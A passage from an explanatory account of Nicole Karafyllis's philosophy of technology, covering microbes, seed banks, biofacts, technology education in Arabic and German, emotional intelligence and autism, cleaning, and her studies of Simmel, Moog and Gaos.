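In plants, A stands for oxygen and H₂A is water, while in sulfur bacteria A is sulfur and H₂A is hydrogen sulfide. The equation made it possible to imagine that life's production of food began with microbes using hydrogen sulfide, long before plants split water. Waszynski and Karafyllis present the letter A as a strong example of reoccupation, because different elements can fill the same empty place. The example works better as an illustration than as evidence, because chemists can test which elements fit the equation, but no experiment can show that progress has taken the place of providence.

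From the 1970s, the American biophysicist Carl Woese studied the history of life by comparing a piece of RNA from the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. He chose this RNA because it changes very slowly in evolution. His comparisons revealed the archaea, a group of microbes without a cell nucleus that are distinct from bacteria. The comparisons also led him to hypothesize early organisms that no one could ever collect. Woese distrusted genetic engineering, but Waszynski and Karafyllis suggest that his method of constructing past organisms helped make it possible to construct synthetic ones later.

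They stress that the newer techniques did not replace cultivation, which is their best argument against a simple story of progress from the culture dish to the computer. Woese needed cultures from specialist collectors, and genetic engineers still need living organisms to put their designs into.

They predict that the next empty position will arise when researchers skip cultivation and sequence DNA straight from the environment. As species die out, a stored genome might then have to stand in for the organism, and the microbe would no longer share life with people. Part of this has since happened. The traditional rules for naming bacteria require a living culture in a public collection, but in 2022 microbiologists introduced a second code, the SeqCode, that accepts a genome sequence instead.

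### From seed bank to database

Seed banks digitised early. Karafyllis and Lammers credit the Braunschweig bank with the world's first computer-based information systems for gene banks, in the early 1970s. It added barcodes in the 1990s. But a database that lists two samples under one name does not show how much they have come to differ. Only the curator knows about some of the changes, and nobody has checked for others. The problem grows as banks link their records into larger data sets.

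More frequent sequencing would fill some of this gap, so the argument is stronger against existing databases than against digitisation itself. Karafyllis's more basic objection is that growth cannot be reduced to information. She writes in the 2019 essay that, since the 1960s, the alliance of genetics with cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and organisms) has encouraged people to see the seed as a carrier of information and the organism as a machine that runs a program.

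She had earlier considered the concept's place in computing in "Biofakte als neue Kategorie der Informatik?" ("Biofacts as a New Category of Computer Science?"), a chapter in a volume in memory of the legal philosopher Ilmar Tammelo. In 2017 Zachmann and Karafyllis still treated the relation between biofacts and "cyberfacts" as a question for future research. They associate cyberfacts with ubiquitous computing, in which engineers build computers into everyday surroundings, and they compare this to how growers redesign a crop's whole environment to keep out disease. They also leave open whether digitisation will move crops away from farming and towards synthetic biology, or lead to digital farming. In a 2018 chapter, "Vom Biofakt zum Cyberfakt" ("From Biofact to Cyberfact"), Karafyllis discusses the seed bank as part of a digitised world network and distinguishes it from a database.

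### Posthumanism and soft robots

Posthumanist writers question the special position of human beings among animals and machines. In 2019, Karafyllis published a short text titled "Posthumanism does not exist" in the art and theory journal *The Large Glass*. In the microbe essay a year later, Waszynski and Karafyllis suggest, half in jest, that microbiologists have had to ask themselves what it is like to be a microbe. They add that people neither can nor should leave the answer to the microbe, a remark at least compatible with the title of the 2019 text.

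In *Technikphilosophie*, a review essay for the journal *Philosophische Rundschau*, Karafyllis (2024) discusses soft robotics together with architecture, general evolution theory, media ecology and bionics (the use of natural models in engineering). Soft robots have flexible bodies, and engineers often copy their shapes and movements from animals. In 2009 she had written a chapter on a related subject, the philosophy of living buildings.

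In the review she questions how much models of biological evolution can explain about culture and society. She has doubts about both the interpretation of culture and the method. She is more hopeful about morphology, the study of form, which she considers a valuable paradigm for the sciences and a candidate for a philosophy of technology that includes living things. Form is a promising basis for comparison because it does not depend on growth. A silicone arm that bends like an octopus's does not grow, so it is an artifact rather than a biofact, but a morphologist can still compare the two arms.

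## What has she written about culture, society and earlier philosophers?

Much of Karafyllis's work on technology has little to do with living things. After two years at a university in the United Arab Emirates, she began to publish on how people in different countries understand and teach technology. She has also written about brain research, cleaning, and philosophers from Francis Bacon to José Gaos.

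### Technology in other languages

Karafyllis was deputy spokesperson of TECHcultures, the Berlin academy's project on science education, and Ortwin Renn was its spokesperson. With two colleagues, they edited the resulting book, *International Science and Technology Education* (Routledge), which covers STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) education in Japan, South Korea, India, Egypt, Brazil, the United States and the Gulf. Its chapters range from Japanese robot toys to company programmes in Hyderabad, India. To compare countries, the team used a group Delphi, in which experts discuss the same questions in small groups and those with outlying answers explain them to everyone else before the next round.

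The book opens with two apparently opposed positions. Karafyllis's chapter is titled "Why 'Technology' is Not Universal", and its subtitle presents the problem as one of language and culture. The next piece is an interview about "Universals in STEM Education" with the engineer Heinz Duddeck and the biologist Randolf Menzel.

German offers a simple example of the language problem. *Technik* means tools and machines but also skilled procedures, such as a pianist's, while *Technologie* originally meant the study of these things. English speakers use "technology" for most of this. Two ministries that promise more "technology" in schools may therefore mean quite different lessons.

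Karafyllis followed the chapter with an article on "technics" and "technology" in Arabic. Arabic writers have dealt with the difficulty of such terms since the Middle Ages. BBAW's *Glossary*, a dictionary of Arabic translations from Greek, records a passage where the translator used both *sina'a* (craft) and *hila* (device or trick) for the Greek *techne*. According to O'Reilly's *Philosophy of Technology*, historians still disagree about what *hiyal*, the plural of *hila*, meant in engineering. The 13th-century engineer al-Jazari defined a device as something man-made that acts against the forces of nature, and gave the lever as his example.

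The choice of word affects whether farming counts as technology. In the 14th century, the historian Ibn Khaldun listed farming among the crafts, but a farmer who sows barley is hardly working against nature in al-Jazari's sense. Modern Arabic has added two words modelled on European ones, *tiqniyya* and *tiknulujiya*.

Differences in vocabulary are weak evidence about technology itself. A lever works the same way whatever people call it, and teachers in Cairo and Berlin can teach the same mechanics. The argument from language is stronger against international surveys, in which researchers ask people about "technology" in several languages and treat the replies as answers to one question.

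Karafyllis's other chapter in the volume is about how economy, gender and culture affect technical subjects at universities in the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. These influences are hard to separate. Oil and gas revenue has allowed governments to build universities quickly, but also to offer citizens well-paid public jobs, so a young man can do well without an engineering degree. Women outnumber men at universities in the Emirates and Qatar, but foreigners hold most private-sector jobs, so the number of women studying science does not reliably show who will work in it.

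### Brains, gender and autism

Gender was central to an earlier book, *Sexualized Brains* (Karafyllis and Ulshöfer, 2008). The book starts from emotional intelligence, an idea that Daniel Goleman popularised in a 1995 bestseller. People usually take it to mean a trainable ability to empathise and to manage their own and other people's feelings. The book connects this idea with another popular one, that male and female brains are essentially different.

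In the review *Über Gehirne, Geschlecht und Emotionen*, Schuh (2011) reports the editors' complaint that old stereotypes about men and women have become stereotypes about brains, and that people now appeal to the brain to settle what is normal for each sex. The editors want to separate what a brain can do from what a person can do. For example, a scan might show that two groups react differently to pictures of sad faces, but comforting a friend is something a person learns among other people.

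The volume has 13 chapters, by historians, psychologists, sociologists and others. Judging by Schuh's account, one of the most useful is the organisational psychologist Myriam Bechtoldt's history of emotional intelligence. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who wrote about it in 1990, treated it as part of intelligence. Goleman's version includes self-control, persistence and hope, which intelligence researchers do not count as signs of intelligence. Researchers also disagree about the tests. High scorers may be more satisfied and successful at work, but may also suffer more stress and illness, and the results show no clear difference between women and men.

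In that case, employers who recruit for emotional intelligence rely on something psychologists cannot agree how to measure. The sociologist Carmen Baumeler adds that it makes employees responsible for adjusting their feelings to the firm's needs. She also argues that Goleman's presentation of the concept as gender-neutral hides inequalities already present in companies, including a masculine idea of the productive worker.

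In her own 76-page chapter, "Oneself as Another?", Karafyllis discusses autism and emotional intelligence together, as pop science that helps to establish "essential" differences. The phrase echoes *The Essential Difference* (2003), in which the British psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen described the typical female brain as built for empathy and the typical male brain as built for understanding systems. He regarded autism as an extreme form of the male brain. On this scheme, an autistic person is the opposite of Goleman's emotionally skilled employee, and a medical diagnosis seems to confirm an everyday stereotype about men. Baron-Cohen said that he was describing averages and that a woman can have a "male" brain, but that makes "essential" a misleading word for the difference. Karafyllis puts the word in quotation marks.

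She returned to the subject in a later chapter, "The virtuous autist". There she argues that "neuroelitism", apparently the more flattering idea that people with certain kinds of brain form an elite, does not serve the common good.

TU Braunschweig lists seven reviews of *Sexualized Brains*, including some in medical and gender studies journals. Schuh praises the book's range, its historical chapters and its criticism of how employers use the concept. But she thinks it only partly achieves its aim, because it introduces emotional intelligence as a provisional idea but later treats it as an established fact. Her main example is a chapter by Kathrin Fahlenbrach and Anne Bartsch, who use emotional intelligence to explain why men prefer action and horror films and women prefer melodrama. Schuh objects that this repeats a stereotype the book should have questioned. The criticism is fair, though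 the risk was hard to avoid once the editors had invited both critics of the concept and researchers who use it.

### Promises about technology

In 2009 Karafyllis published "Facts or Fiction?", a chapter on the methodological and ethical problems of vision assessment. Vision assessment is a branch of technology assessment for technologies that are still mainly promises, as much of nanotechnology was at the time. Assessors examine the promises, including who makes them and what those people assume about society.

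The methodological problem is that they have few facts to check such a vision against. The ethical problem is that taking a far-fetched vision seriously may make it look more likely and draw attention away from technologies already in use. A year later Karafyllis wrote an encyclopaedia entry on Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher who had criticised ethicists for debating imagined technologies as if they were about to arrive.

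Visions of this kind are centuries old. In *New Atlantis* (1627), Francis Bacon described a research institute whose gardeners make plants flower out of season and bear larger fruit. He wanted knowledge of nature to produce useful works, and later critics have blamed him for the modern urge to dominate nature. Karafyllis was one of four editors of the two-volume *Philosophies of Technology: Francis Bacon and his Contemporaries* (Brill, 2008). She had already edited a journal issue on early modern technology with one of the others, Gisela Engel, in 2004. Reading Bacon alongside his contemporaries helps to show how much of his programme was original.

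In *Putzen als Passion* (2013), Karafyllis looks at a more recent promise, the household robot. In 1988 a journalist at the *Los Angeles Times* asked thirty futurologists what the world would be like in 25 years. They expected homes to have several robots that would cook, clean, and wash and fold the laundry. When *The Guardian* checked the predictions in 2013, satellite navigation had arrived but the household robots had not. Karafyllis suspects that talk of household and care robots had distracted people from the real priorities of robotics, which were military and industrial, though she puts this partly as a question and gives no spending figures. She also offers a simpler explanation, that housework looks easy but is technically very hard.

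### Cleaning and the conduct of life

*Putzen als Passion* ("Cleaning as a Passion") is a humorous book for general readers, but much of it is philosophy of technology. Karafyllis regards cleaning as a cultural technique, like writing or cooking. People who do it well know about the dirt, the surface under it and how to separate the two. She writes that a consumer society is in fact a cleaning society. New products now come with several pages of care instructions, so people need more and more knowledge of cleaning, but she thinks few have it.

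She describes modern attitudes to cleaning as a double bind, a set of demands that people cannot satisfy together. Society insists on cleanliness, teaches no one how to clean, and looks down on those who do the work. Professional cleaners come very early or very late, so office staff rarely see them at work and notice only the results.

The book also contains a small theory of means and ends. Manufacturers of specialised cleaners start from a purpose, such as cleaning stainless steel, and develop a product for it. Households traditionally start with a product, such as a bottle of vinegar essence, and wonder what they could clean with it. Owners of pressure washers and dishwashers do the same. Karafyllis compares this to believing that one screwdriver will solve every problem in a workshop.

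In a mock-academic chapter, she sorts the difficulties of cleaning under philosophical headings, such as the infinite regress of having to clean the cleaning equipment. She then describes four types of cleaner: the hygienist, the aesthete, the functionalist and the psychoanalyst, who has to bring hidden dirt to light. She makes a more serious point with a pun on the German *Lösung*, which means both a solution to a problem and a chemical solution. A cleaner who dissolves dirt only dilutes it until nobody can see it, and Karafyllis thinks many supposed solutions to problems are like this. She therefore considers purity an illusion, although she thinks cleanliness is possible for a time.

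In an interview with Fengler (2014) for the news agency dpa, Karafyllis raised a related worry about disinfectants. She objected to sterilising a home rather than just cleaning it, because some people seem to see the home as an extension of their body that they must rid of contamination. She returned to contamination four years later in her project on microbes in libraries.

The argument is weakest on who does the cleaning. Karafyllis says that cleaning her own flat is part of determining her own life, so she cannot delegate it, and she compares cleaning to sport, which also produces nothing lasting. This is a good reply to academics who say that a cleaner frees them for something meaningful, but it offers much less to people who clean offices for a living. In the interview she demands more social recognition for them, but they could get it and still be badly paid. The readers she is arguing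 with may also be a minority. Fengler's article comes with a Forsa survey in which more than 90 per cent of Germans said they clean at home themselves, with women doing twice as much as men.

Two public radio stations covered the book in 2013. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Asche zu Asche, Staub zu Staub* (2014) reported that she regretted the lack of television shows about cleaning, which would give the skill some prestige.

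The next year Karafyllis edited a more academic volume on how people live, *Das Leben führen?* ("Leading Life?"). The question mark casts doubt on whether anyone can lead a life. The subtitle places the conduct of life (*Lebensführung*) between the philosophy of technology and the philosophy of life. Someone who plans a career or tracks their sleep is treating life as a process to control. Philosophers of life reply that this person is also living the life they are trying to control, and cannot step outside it as an engineer steps back from a machine.

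### Simmel and his circle

Georg Simmel (1858–1918) put this problem at the centre of his late philosophy. He held that life constantly produces forms, such as tools, laws and works of art, because it cannot do without them. The forms then become fixed and develop by their own rules, until they constrain the life that produced them. Simmel saw this as a tragedy of culture. In his theory, technology is also part of life from the beginning, which helps to explain why he appeals to Karafyllis, who studies how living and technical things grow together.

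Karafyllis has written several pieces on Simmel and his followers, including work for a 2021 Simmel handbook. TU Braunschweig names three philosophers she has studied in connection with Simmel: Willy Moog, Moog's friend Herman Schmalenbach (1885–1950) and José Gaos. Schmalenbach is known mainly for a 1922 essay on the *Bund*, a group held together by shared feeling. He added it to the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies's older categories of community and society.

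Moog has the clearest link to Simmel, whom he heard lecture in Berlin as a student. *Willy Moog (1888-1935)* (Karafyllis, 2015) covers his life in 719 pages. He took his doctorate at Giessen in 1909 with a dissertation on nature and the self in Goethe's poetry. He was a pacifist but had to serve in the First World War, at a customs office on the eastern border. In 1917 he published a book on Kant's views of war and peace. He qualified as a university teacher at Greifswald in 1919 with a study of psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are really laws of how people think. At the end of 1924 he became professor of philosophy, education and psychology in Braunschweig, and TU Braunschweig dates its philosophy department from this appointment.

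Moog was dean of the faculty of cultural studies from 1927 to 1930. According to the university, the faculty's duty to teach "world views" in those years included teaching Nazi ideology. This can apply only to the very end of his term, since the Nazis did not enter the state government until autumn 1930. Moog came into serious conflict with them in the following years and took his own life in 1935. Karafyllis also found that his family was related to Robert Moog, the American synthesizer pioneer.

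She has continued to work on Moog since the biography. In April 2023 she lectured on the speech he gave for Kant's 200th birthday in 1924, and in 2025 she published an open-access volume that marks the institute's centenary and 300 years since Kant's birth.

José Gaos (1900–1969) translated Moog's 1930 book on Hegel and his school into Spanish in 1931. Gaos, a pupil of the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, left Spain during the Civil War and settled in Mexico in 1938. Karafyllis and María Antonia González Valerio edited a volume of his writings, *Filosofía de la técnica*. Most of the texts date from 1959 and 1967. The editors wrote the preface together, González Valerio added a 71-page essay, and footnotes fill about a third of the space given to Gaos's own texts. They also planned a German edition.

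Gaos used "technocracy" to mean the domination of life by technology, which is broader than the usual meaning of rule by experts. His main complaint was about speed. He wrote that people now do more in the same time, but that each thing is shorter and therefore shallower. In his view, an emotion can flare up in an instant, while a passion needs years. In a 1967 lecture on cybernetics, he feared that human beings would become completely mechanised.

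The editors base the volume on three hypotheses. The first is that Gaos had a Mexican view of technology, deeply ambivalent about its promises, because industrialisation came to Latin America largely from outside. Zirión Quijano (2024), in *José Gaos, Filosofía de la técnica*, thinks "ambivalent" is far too mild and finds Gaos frankly pessimistic. He can recall only one technique that delighted Gaos, the skill of a pickpocket who stole his wages on a bus.

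According to the second hypothesis, Gaos's method is phenomenological, because he tests the promises of technology against everyday life, including his own as a professor in Mexico City. Zirión Quijano doubts the label but finds the observation behind it perceptive. Cisneros Arciga (2025), in *José Gaos, Filosofía de la técnica*, prefers to explain the personal tone by Gaos's belief that philosophers always think from their own circumstances. He adds that Gaos was rather comfortable, since he lived in one of the city's wealthier districts.

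Cisneros Arciga admires the notes as an introduction but accuses the editors of over-interpreting. For example, they connect a remark about the general and the specific with the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, but he thinks Gaos was only working towards his own idea of the human being as a traveller. He is also cautious about Simmel's influence and prefers to speak of affinities. Simmel and Gaos both wrote about the pace of life in a big city, but Gaos could have observed it without reading Simmel. This matters for Karafyllis's grouping of the three philosophers, because the connection to Simmel is well documented for Moog but much looser for Gaos.

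The third hypothesis is that Gaos's account of technology involves a dispute with the natural sciences over the concept of nature. Zirión Quijano replies that the selected texts hardly mention nature, although Gaos discussed Darwin and modern physics in other lectures of the same course. The concept of nature is one of Karafyllis's main subjects. She co-edited *Naturphilosophie* (2017), a German textbook on the philosophy of nature. Her co-editors included Thomas Kirchhoff and Kristian Köchy, her critic in the 2006 debate. She also co-edits PHYSIS, a book series on the philosophy of nature at Karl Alber, the Freiburg publisher of her Moog biography.
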